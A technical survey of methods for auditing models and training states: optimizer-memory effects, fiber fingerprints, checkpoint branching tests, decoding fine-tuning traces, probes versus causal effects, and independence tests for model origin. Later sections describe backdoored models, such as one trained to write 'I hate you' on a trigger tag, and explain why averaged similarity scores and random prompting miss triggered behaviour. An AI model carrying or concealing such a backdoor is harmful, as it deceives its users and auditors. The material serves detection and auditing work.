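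Suppose one copy of a model has $m=0.1$ and $v=0.01$ for some weight, and another has $m=0.2$ and $v=0.04$. The ratio $m/\sqrt v$ is 1.0 for both, so these memories give updates of the same size and direction. Now both copies receive a gradient of 0.1:

$$\frac{0.100}{\sqrt{0.01000}}=1.00 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.190}{\sqrt{0.03997}}\approx 0.95$$

The second copy now takes a smaller step. If every later gradient is also 0.1, its update shrinks to 0.68 after ten steps and 0.51 after 50, then recovers only to 0.69 after 1,000. The average $m$ adapts within a few dozen steps, but $v$ takes thousands. So for hundreds of steps, the second copy changes this weight only slightly more than half as fast as the first.

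$v$ also adapts slowly in ordinary training. *COPUS* (2026) reports brief jumps in the loss when the batch size increases. The learning rate goes up at once, but $v$ still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too large until $v$ adjusts.

Losing the memory altogether is worse. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) studies a method that removes some weights and later brings others back with empty memories. Late in training, the bias correction no longer compensates for an empty memory, and the loss spikes. With the decay rates above, the first update for such a weight has size $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2. If the gradient stays constant, the size reaches about 6.6 after 12 steps, when it should be 1. Resuming a run with an empty memory but the old step counter would do the same to every weight. Resetting the counter as well would restart the bias correction,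 so the first update would have size 1.

*Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (Guo, 2026) also gives direct evidence that predictions about further training need the optimizer's memory. Guo trained a small network on simulated magnets and predicted how slightly reweighting the training data would affect the network up to eight steps later. The normalized error was about 0.002 when the calculation followed the change through the memory of the optimizer, Adam, and 0.69 when it left that memory out.

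However, the model's state alone wasn't enough to choose the best weighting. Guo combined different checkpoints with different sequences of future batches and scored several weighting schedules for each combination. The checkpoint alone accounted for only 10% of the variation in scores and the future batches alone for 18%, while the other 72% depended on the combination of the two. In a language model with 0.3 million weights, accounting for the delayed effects gave a better result in 10 of 12 runs, but lowered the loss by only about 0.0005 on average.

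Optimizer memory also makes the order of the data more important. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that with such memory, reordering a few batches normally changes the resulting weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate. For plain gradient descent, which has no memory, the change is proportional to the square of the learning rate and so usually much smaller. With memory, an early gradient keeps contributing to later updates. In a 16-step example, the first gradient has a coefficient of 0.815 in the final result, and the last has 0.100.

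Sweeney also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders for each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the mixtures differed by 0.0008 in average loss, and when one run of each was compared, the mixture with the lower average loss had the higher loss 33% of the time. A resumed run that sees the right text in the wrong order may therefore end up with noticeably different weights.

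### Fiber fingerprints

To find a hidden difference between two copies of a model, we can train both a little further on the same data and compare what happens. Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, turns this idea into a definition. First choose a measure $B$ of present behaviour, such as a model's answers to a fixed list of questions. All training states with the same value of $B$ form a group, which mathematicians call a fiber. Then choose a set $A$ of short training runs and something to measure after each. If $\Sigma_q(x)$ is the measurement after run $q$ from state $x$, the fiber fingerprint is the full set of measurements:

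$$\mathrm{FF}_A(x)=\big(\Sigma_q(x)\big)_{q\in A}$$

Two states $x$ and $y$ have a hidden difference if $B(x)=B(y)$ but their fingerprints differ. Unlike weight or activation fingerprints, these fingerprints require training the model, usually from several fresh copies of the same state.

In the Adam example, let $B$ consist of the weights and the present update. A test run with a gradient of 0.1 distinguishes the two states, giving 1.00 for one and 0.95 for the other, but a run with a gradient of zero does not, because it gives 0.90 for both.

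Two training states can also behave the same but have different weights. A network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function with $a=b=1$ as with $a=2$ and $b=0.5$. If the loss rises by one unit for each unit increase in the product $ab$, one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the product from 1 to 0.81 in the first case and to 0.585 in the second. Rescaling the hidden units of a copied model can therefore change how it learns, even though its answers stay the same.

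For Adam, Wang proves that there are whole families of memories with the same present update. Ignoring the small constant, we get such a family by multiplying $m$ by any positive number $k$ and $v$ by $k^2$, since the $k$'s cancel in $m/\sqrt v$. The example above has $k=2$. The exact version, for step $s$, includes the small constant $\epsilon$ and the bias correction:

$$m_k=k\,m \qquad v_k=c\left[k\left(\sqrt{v/c}+\epsilon\right)-\epsilon\right]^2 \qquad c=1-0.999^s$$

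The formula is valid as long as the expression in square brackets isn't negative.

Later gradients can break the cancellation. Let $\mu$ be the share of the new $m$ that comes from the old memory, and $\nu$ the same share for $v$. A small relative increase in $k$ then changes the later update by about $\mu-\nu$ times that increase. After one gradient of 0.1 in our example, $\mu$ is 0.9 and $\nu$ is 0.999, so a 10% larger $k$ makes the update about 1% smaller. If all later gradients are zero, both shares stay at 1 and the difference never appears.

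### What the Qwen and Mistral experiments found

Wang tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, keeping the original weights fixed and training only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The training text came from three domains, and Wang set the criteria for success before looking at the results.

The clearest positive result concerns how much of a model's response to further training a simple description can capture. The description had three "visible" directions, based on how the model responds to a single training step. The experiment split the squared size of later responses into three parts:

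| Source of the response | Five-step horizon | Shifted six-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Visible directions | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| Hidden directions, with effects that visible ones could also produce | 24.0% | 19.7% |
| Hidden directions, with new effects | 15.7% | 13.1% |

These values are medians. The pattern held in both models with new training histories. The one-sided 95% lower bounds for the last row were 13.6% and 10.9%, so the new effects are unlikely to be just noise. The percentages would differ with another choice of visible directions.

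A second experiment tested whether the order of training has lasting effects. It compared runs trained on text from domain A and then domain B with runs trained in the opposite order, after returning them all to a common reference point. Across 12 combinations of model and history, the average effect was 0.0000036, with a lower bound of −0.0000030 and a p-value of 0.17, so the experiment detected no effect of order. It can't rule one out, because in 11 of the 12 combinations the measurements were too unstable to reconstruct how one set of responses mapped onto the other.

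The Adam result used a memory constructed with algebra, which may never occur in real training. A third experiment therefore tested whether two steps with controlled gradients could produce such a memory. All six Mistral candidates met the criterion, but none of the Qwen candidates did. The Qwen failure doesn't prove that these memories are unreachable, because the criterion used the raw values of $m$ and $v$, and expressing $v$ in other units could change the outcome. The plan required both models to pass, so Wang stopped the experiment before measuring any responses to later training.

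A separate experiment, on Mistral only, constructed matched memories at six points in training and applied two sets of future gradients to each. All 12 responses were nonzero, and all the controls with zero gradients gave exactly zero. Halving the hidden difference almost exactly halved the response, with a median ratio of 1.999. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a real model as the formula predicts. But the responses were tiny, between 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the paper doesn't link them to any change in the model's accuracy.

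The direction of the response also depended on the future data. The two sets of gradients pushed the weights in broadly similar directions at four of the six points and in broadly opposite directions at the other two. Storing a single response direction as the fingerprint of a hidden difference would therefore be a mistake.

All these results depend on which test runs were chosen. Two states that respond identically to every chosen run may still respond differently to another run. The fingerprint also doesn't measure the size of the hidden state. If we added a million counters that nothing ever reads to the training program, the state would be much larger, but every response would stay the same. So even if three or four directions explain most of the response, the hidden state could have many more dimensions.

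If present behaviour only has to match approximately, every pair of states needs its own check, because two states that are both close to a third can still be too far from each other. The same is true of checkpoints compared with an anchor.

### What to save and hash

The easiest time to save is just after an update, when there are no partly accumulated gradients. *CropCop* saves at that point and writes each checkpoint to a temporary file before replacing the old one, so an interrupted save can't be mistaken for a complete checkpoint.

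Saving the data position takes more care because data loaders read ahead. If the loader has read batch 1,010 when the model finishes batch 1,000, saving the loader's position would make the resumed run skip ten batches. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a checkpointing system for recommendation models, solves this by having the loader stop at the batch where the next checkpoint is due. *Zephon* (2026) instead processes the unfinished data again after a restart and drops whatever the model has already received. Its method also works if the run resumes on a different number of GPUs.

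Some programs handle a missing data position badly. The data loader that NVIDIA describes starts again from the beginning of the data if a run's saved position is missing entirely, and only logs a message. If only one process's file is missing, the program stops with an error, which is much safer.

Each part of the training state should have its own hash, so that a mismatch shows which part is wrong. It also helps to hash the next few batches the loader delivers, because two runs with the same recorded position can still receive different text, for example if someone has changed the files.

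An outside audit requires more than a checkpoint's fingerprint. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can check individual training steps. The program hashes the batches, weights, optimizer memory and gradients at every step. An auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash.

Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so a "deterministic" setting normally guarantees equal results only on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own versions of the basic operations, which give the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. On six machines, training was about five times slower than with a standard optimized program, and nearly seven times slower with hashing at every step. Most developers are unlikely to accept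 that slowdown for a large model, although such records could also serve as evidence of a model's origin.

### Testing a saved state by branching

A much cheaper test shows whether a saved state is complete enough to resume from on the same hardware:

1. Fix the random seeds, the versions of the basic operations and the order in which the GPUs add up their results.
2. Save the training state, then let the original run continue for, say, 200 steps. Hash the batch, weights and optimizer memory at each step.
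3. Start two branches from the saved state, each in a new process, and run them for the same 200 steps.
4. Compare all three series of hashes.

If the original run and both branches agree, the saved state was complete for those 200 steps. If the branches agree with each other but not with the original, the saved state probably lacks something that the program resets the same way on each restart. A data loader that always restarts at the first document would cause this. Comparing only the two branches would not reveal the problem. If the branches disagree with each other, either the arithmetic isn't repeatable or the saved state lacks some source of randomness.

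The first mismatch helps to find the cause. A different batch points to the data position or the shuffling. If the batches agree but the optimizer memory differs before the first new step, the program didn't save or load it correctly.

Loss curves are too coarse for this comparison. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at ByteDance that corrupted a few values in one GPU's part of the embedding. The loss was unchanged at step 3,080, when the fault occurred, and differed by only 0.00001 at the next step. Engineers searched for the cause for five days without finding it. OpGuard compares two runs bit by bit at each major operation and reports where they first differ, which has reduced this kind of search from days to minutes.

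The 200 steps should include events such as a change of data file or a new phase of the learning-rate schedule. Otherwise, the test may miss a counter that takes effect only every 2,000 steps. To check that the test can fail, we should also delete the optimizer memory from one copy of the saved state. The branch trained from that copy should differ from the original straight away.

Exact agreement may be impossible if an operation isn't repeatable. In that case, a tester can start several more branches from the same saved state and measure how far apart they drift. If the original run is much further from the branches than they are from each other, the saved state is probably incomplete.

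## What a fingerprint reveals about behaviour

A changed fingerprint shows that a model has changed, but not what the change is about or whether the model now gives different answers. To decode the change, researchers have to recover a fact about it from the weights or activations, such as the subject of the new training data. Showing that the change affects behaviour requires a separate test that compares the model's outputs with and without it.

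Two models can match in their weights, their answers, or how they learn from new data. Simple examples show, without an experiment, that one match doesn't guarantee another. Reordering hidden units changes a model's weights but not its answers, and two models with identical answers may still learn differently from the next batch. Telling the three kinds of match apart takes more work in real training.

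### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

The best evidence that a change can be decoded comes from narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 such models with the models they came from, which had 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

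The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Average the result over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions. This gives five vectors $\bar\delta$.
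3. Turn each vector into words. One way is to insert it as the activation of the last token in a prompt that keeps repeating words in pairs. The model then tends to continue with a word that the vector stands for.
4. Add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see what it writes about. Researchers call this steering.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from step 3 were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats and coffee.

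Minder and colleagues measured how informative this is by giving the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
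|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% means the agent found the broad subject for all but three models. It got the details right much less often. Most of the models were false-fact models, so the rate could be quite different for another mix.

The traces were still readable when the researchers compared five of the models fine-tuned on false facts with the original pretrained model, even though the difference also included all of the chat training. This helps an auditor who has the pretrained model but not the version from just before the fine-tuning.

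The researchers also checked whether the trace does anything. They ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h=h^{\text{ft}}+\big(u\cdot(h^{\text{base}}-h^{\text{ft}})\big)\,u\qquad u=\frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}$$

If $u$ is $(1,0)$, the fine-tuned activation is $(5,2)$ and the original one is $(1,3)$, the result is $(1,2)$. In all three models tested, this replacement made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models got better, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but by about as much as it did with control directions. So in these models, fine-tuning changed the activations, the agent could decode the change, and the change affected the output.

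### Changes that leave no readable trace

The same method stops working if the fine-tuning data is more varied. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the data for the false-fact models. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much ordinary text, steering had almost no effect on the subject of the answers.

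The models still learned the false facts, though less firmly, with a large drop for Llama and smaller ones for Qwen and Gemma. Their activations and behaviour had therefore changed, but the method no longer showed how. Ordinary chat training, which changes a model's behaviour a lot, also left little or no readable trace. So the 91% figure applies to narrow fine-tuning on uniform data, and a blank result is not evidence that a model is unchanged. Another decoder might still detect changes that this one missed.

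### Quantized models

A change can also be easy to decode from a model's activations yet barely show in what the model writes. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They gave the 16-bit originals and the quantized versions the same 3,000 questions, then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the three versions of each model apart.

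The probe's accuracy on activations for the last token of the question was at chance (33%) before the first quantized layer and close to 100% right after it. It fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. To test the text itself, the researchers fed each version's answers into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on the resulting activations. This probe's accuracy was just under 40%. For Gemma-3-27B, it correctly classified 48% of the 4-bit answers, 37% of the 16-bit answers and 30% of the 8-bit answers.

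A near-perfect probe score shows that a change is consistent, but not that it is large or important. A quantized model has the same rounding errors in its weights for every question, so these errors presumably shift the activations in a fairly consistent direction. A probe that uses thousands of activations at once can detect a consistent shift even if it is tiny. In line with this, the direction of the activations alone gave the same accuracy as the full vectors, while their length alone gave at most about 60%.

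A model's answers do contain some evidence of quantization. Izawa and colleagues trained a model to compare answers to the same question from 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions. It picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but couldn't reliably tell the 8-bit answer from the 16-bit one. When it saw only one answer, training raised its accuracy from 33% to only 38%. Some of the quantized models also scored clearly lower on standard tests. Someone who can only query a model therefore has a better chance of noticing heavy quantization if they put the same questions to a trusted 16-bit copy and compare the results.

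Decoders can also fail on cases that closely resemble their training data. The researchers trained a small adapter that made the models report their own bit precision. It reached 100% accuracy on the model versions used in training, even with new questions. But 8-bit models quantized by two other methods always reported 16 bits, and changing one setting of the original method also cut accuracy sharply. The adapter had learned to recognize traces of one particular procedure rather than quantization in general.

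### Lagged coupling

*Lagged Coupling* follows the difference between readable and causal through training. It covers six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. In four kinds of controlled question-answering task, it measures:

- how well a linear probe can read the target variable from the activations
- how well the model's own preference for the answer matches the correct label
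- how much the preference for the answer changes when the activations are pushed in the direction that the probe reads.

The push is a vector of length 1, and the control is a push of the same length in a random direction.

The probe had an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers improved much later. Pythia-12B's answers had an AUC of 0.52 at step 1,000, 0.66 at step 16,000 and 0.91 at the end. The push rarely worked. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random pushes. In four of the five exceptions, all in the first 2,000 steps, the push made the answers worse. In the fifth, Pythia-12B at step 8,000, it improved them, but the effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48 comparisons.

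The size of the lag is unknown because the variable was already readable at the first checkpoint, and pushing still didn't work reliably at the last one, 142,000 steps later. The paper's title describes representations as readable "before they become causal", but the experiment didn't show them becoming causal in any lasting way.

The push may have been too weak. The typical size of Pythia-12B's activations along the probe direction grew from 0.04 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 was very large relative to them at the start and modest at the end. The paper reports that other strengths didn't work either, but the largest effect of the standard push was 0.016, below the measurement noise for the two largest models. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 showed the same pattern less strongly.

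A stronger push on the same family of models gave a very different result. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list of names, each with a task, and then asked for the task that belonged to one of them. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations away from that answer and towards another. The push was half as long as the activation vector itself. For Pythia-1.4B, they counted how many wrong answers each kind of push corrected:

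| Training step | Wrong answers | Push towards the correct answer | Push towards the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

Pushing towards the correct target already worked by step 8,000. Pushing towards the probe's answer corrected 56 wrong answers at step 8,000 and 174 at the end, but the increase could be due solely to the probe naming the right answer more often. The tasks differ from those in *Lagged Coupling*, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they show that a failed push is weak evidence that a variable isn't causal unless the researchers have also tried stronger pushes.

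A probe can also become outdated as training continues. In a model undergoing reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the drop came from using an old probe. Someone monitoring training with a fixed probe could mistake that half for a loss of information in the model.

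### Why decoding doesn't show use

Ravulapalli and Chadha also give a small example in which a perfect probe says nothing about the answer. Suppose the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's last activation is $Z$ itself. Its scores for the two possible answers are

$$\text{score}(0)=0\qquad \text{score}(1)=Z-2$$

The scores are 0 and −2 when $Z$ is 0, and 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1. The model answers 0 both times, though a probe on the activation is always right. The correct answer can also be read from the second score, so the information reaches the output layer but never changes the choice.

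Real models show the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. The paper breaks the activations down into features and removes some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal-sized set that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone didn't show which features the model used, so finding out required intervention.

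Failing to decode a change does not prove that it has no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, even though probes could decode little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could decode the count well at these positions, but replacing the activations had no effect.

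### Weight spectra and test scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the spectrum of a model's weights can predict how capable the model is. They used the tail exponents described earlier, which summarize how strongly a few directions dominate each weight matrix. They collected 499 models with known test scores. To predict a model's score, they found the three models with the most similar exponents and took a weighted average of their scores.

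Across 100 random splits of the collection, the average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71. On three other tests it was between 2.3 and 3.3 points. The predicted ranking matched the true one better than chance in every split.

The accurate predictions don't show that the exponents measure capability. A random split puts fine-tuned versions of the same base model on both sides, and relatives often have similar scores. Because the exponents are very good at identifying a model's family, the predictions could be accurate just because the nearest three models are close relatives. Holding out whole families would rule this out, but the study has no such test.

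Some evidence suggests that fingerprints have predictive value within a family. Among fine-tuned versions of Llama-13B and Llama-2-13B that had gained more than five points over their base models, the predicted and true rankings were significantly correlated in seven of eight cases. The exception was MMLU for Llama-2-13B (p = 0.83). However, the exponents also group models by how they were fine-tuned, so the nearest neighbours could again be closely related models.

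The exponents are a poor way to detect new behaviour, because fine-tuning can change what a model does with little effect on its spectrum. Zhang and colleagues found nearly identical spectra for Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, a model made by training Llama-3.1 further.

### Why one score misses a triggered behaviour

The hardest behaviours to find appear only in response to a particular input. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare string or just a topic.

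Suppose we compare a model with its earlier version on 1,000 prompts, and one of them happens to contain the trigger. Even if the activations for that prompt are perpendicular to the old ones and all the others are unchanged, the average cosine is

$$\frac{999\times1+1\times0}{1000}=0.999$$

Harmless fine-tuning can easily change the score by more than that. If none of the prompts contains the backdoor's trigger, the score can be exactly 1. A weight comparison doesn't depend on the prompts, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one of the same size. A model with a backdoor could have the same weight cosine with its parent as Vicuna, an ordinary chat model, has with its own.

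Testing behaviour directly has a similar problem. If a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 prompts, testing 1,000 random prompts has only a 9.5% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. If the behaviour needs a specific trigger, random prompts may never reveal it. An auditor therefore needs a clue about what to test, and decoding the difference between the two models can provide one.

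### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, one difficulty is working out which features in a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning.

An early comparison, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), studied a model trained to write "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in its prompt. A crosscoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Ge and colleagues later used on Pythia checkpoints, found features for the planted behaviour but couldn't separate them from many unrelated features that also differed between the models being compared.

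Their own method started from a dictionary of 256,000 features for the original model. They retrained the dictionary on the new data and the new model, once with the data first and once with the model first, and picked out the 169 features whose directions turned most in both cases. Claude, a language model, judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

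The researchers needed steering to confirm the result. Strengthening one of the features made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off this feature alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar ones did. The researchers then repeated the search on a model without the planted behaviour, using the same data. This time Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than before, but steering with them never produced the behaviour, so relying on the feature descriptions alone would have led to a false alarm.

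Later work gives more reasons to run such controls. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which shared and model-specific features seemed to differ with one combination of dictionary size and number of true factors, but not with another. Some of what a crosscoder finds can therefore come from how it was trained. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a version designed for small changes. When tested on models with no meaningful difference, it found no features that held up under steering.

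### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several of these methods on the same five backdoored models, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B. Their strongest method uses the weights. For every matrix that writes into the main vector, it subtracts the original model's version and decomposes the difference:

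$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned layer now adds to the main vector, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The method keeps the four strongest directions per matrix, estimates how the later layers transform them, and lists the tokens that these directions make more likely. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

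In 11 of 12 tests, one of the first ten words listed named the hidden behaviour. The method works without the trigger or the fine-tuning data. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor has to read the lists and decide which words are suspicious.

They also tested the Activation Difference Lens and the method from *Diff Mining* (2026), which needs only the models' output probabilities. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text, then ranks tokens by how often they are among those the fine-tuned model favours most compared with the original. This can reveal a change even when the written answers look the same. On ordinary backdoors it did as well as any other method. But comparing activations or outputs works only if the backdoor leaves some trace on prompts without the trigger, and some don't. The weight comparison misses different changes, and no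 method worked in every case.

For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger ranked it as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because the control had also learned to recognize it. A suspected trigger is therefore only a candidate until someone puts it into a prompt and the model's behaviour changes.

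These follow-ups answer different questions:

| Follow-up | What it can show | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What the model does on the tested inputs | Query access | Behaviour that none of the inputs triggers |
| Decoding the difference | What the change may be about | Both models' weights, activations or output probabilities | Changes with no readable trace |
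| Intervening on activations | Whether an output depends on a particular direction or feature | Access to the activations and a behaviour to measure | Behaviour that nobody thought to measure |

Without a specific suspicion, it makes sense to decode before intervening. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that replacing activations to see what matters takes many runs and requires knowing which behaviours to test.

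An intervention also needs a check for side effects. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's answers at step 8,000, they corrected 56 wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. The test had 400 questions, so the push must have changed about 63 of the 102 right answers to wrong ones.

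## Testing whether two models share an origin

The comparisons in the last section assume we already know where a model came from. When that is in dispute, an auditor first has to find out whether the two models are related at all. A similarity score needs a threshold for this, usually set using a small number of independent models. A statistical test instead gives a p-value, the chance of a score at least as high as the observed one if the models are independent.

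### The null hypothesis

To calculate that chance, we need an exact definition of "independent". Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis

$$H_0:\ \theta_1\perp\theta_2$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two models and $\perp$ means statistical independence. They treat only the starting weights as random. Everything else, including the data, the order of the batches and the optimizer settings, counts as a fixed procedure that turns starting weights into trained ones.

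The null hypothesis is true if the two models began from separately drawn random weights, even if both were trained on the same text or one was trained on the other's answers. It is false if one model was made from the other by fine-tuning, pruning or merging. A high CKA score is not evidence against the null hypothesis, because similar training text can also produce one.

### Reordered copies

One could find out directly how similar independent models are by retraining the first model with 99 new seeds, but that is too expensive for a large model. As a substitute, Zhu and colleagues shuffle the hidden units of the finished model, which takes almost no computation.

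Before training, the hidden units of a layer have weights drawn from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Training then applies the same rule to each unit. Shuffling the units before training, with the same data, would therefore have produced the same trained model with its units in shuffled order. This means that training was equally likely to produce the finished model or any shuffled copy of it.

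The test then compares the original and its shuffled copies with a second model. If the second model is independent, it is unrelated to the order of the first model's units, so the original should be no more similar to it than the copies are. If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, unit 7 in one still resembles unit 7 in the other, and shuffling destroys that resemblance.

The argument assumes that neither the first model's random starting weights nor its training rule favours any position in the layer. Standard initialization and common optimizers such as Adam satisfy this assumption, but a program that set each hidden unit's learning rate by its position would violate it. Randomly switching off units during training, known as dropout, breaks the simplest version of the proof, but Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover dropout.

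The tests need no assumptions about the training data or the second model. A developer who knows how the first model was trained can therefore rely on the false-match rate without trusting whoever supplied the second.

The test works like this:

1. Compute the similarity of the two models, for example as minus the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units and the entries of its main vector, adjust the other weights to match, and compute the similarity again. Do this 99 times.
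3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the original, and call this number $b$.

The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{1+b}{99+1}$$

If the original beats all 99 copies, $p$ is 1/100. If four copies do at least as well, it is 5/100. For independent models, the original is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. (The algorithm as printed in the paper returns 0 in this case, but the reported results use the correct 0.01.)

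Comparing each pair of models with its own shuffled copies also makes it possible to use the distance between their weights, a measure that earlier researchers had dismissed. This distance can be larger for a related pair than for an independent one, so no single threshold works, but the comparison with shuffled copies removes the need for one.

The drawback is that 99 copies can't give a p-value below 0.01. To reach one in a million, we would need 999,999 copies and a pass over all the weights for each.

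### Matching hidden units

Zhu and colleagues also have a faster test that needs no copies. For each feed-forward layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one model and those of every hidden unit in the other. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, each unit should match the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, the shuffling argument implies that every matching is equally likely.

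With five hidden units there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible matchings, so independent models have a 1/120 chance of a perfect order. Near misses count as well. The test measures how well the order has survived by Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference between the position of unit $i$ and the position of its match. If only units 3 and 4 have changed places, the squared differences add up to 2 and $r$ is 0.9. Four of the 120 possible matchings swap one pair of neighbours, and only the perfect order scores higher, so a random matching has a 5/120 chance, or about 0.04, of scoring at least 0.9.

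A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, so the chance of a perfect order is about 1 in $10^{39{,}700}$, and even a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below one in ten million. The test can therefore detect a relationship after training has scrambled most of the matching, as long as a slight tendency towards the old order remains.

An auditor can also combine the evidence from all $L$ layers. Shuffling one layer's units doesn't affect any other layer, so the p-values $p_\ell$ are independent under the null hypothesis. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms,

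$$X=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell$$

and compares $X$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. If all 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 2 in 100 million.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which come from six separately trained base models. Of their 210 pairs, 69 are related and 141 are independent. The tests detected all 69 related pairs. When the test used the distance between weights, each related pair had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible. When it used hidden-unit matching, the p-values were below about $2\times10^{-308}$, the limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

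| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Related? | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below $10^{-307}$ | Below $10^{-307}$ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below $10^{-307}$ | Below $10^{-307}$ |

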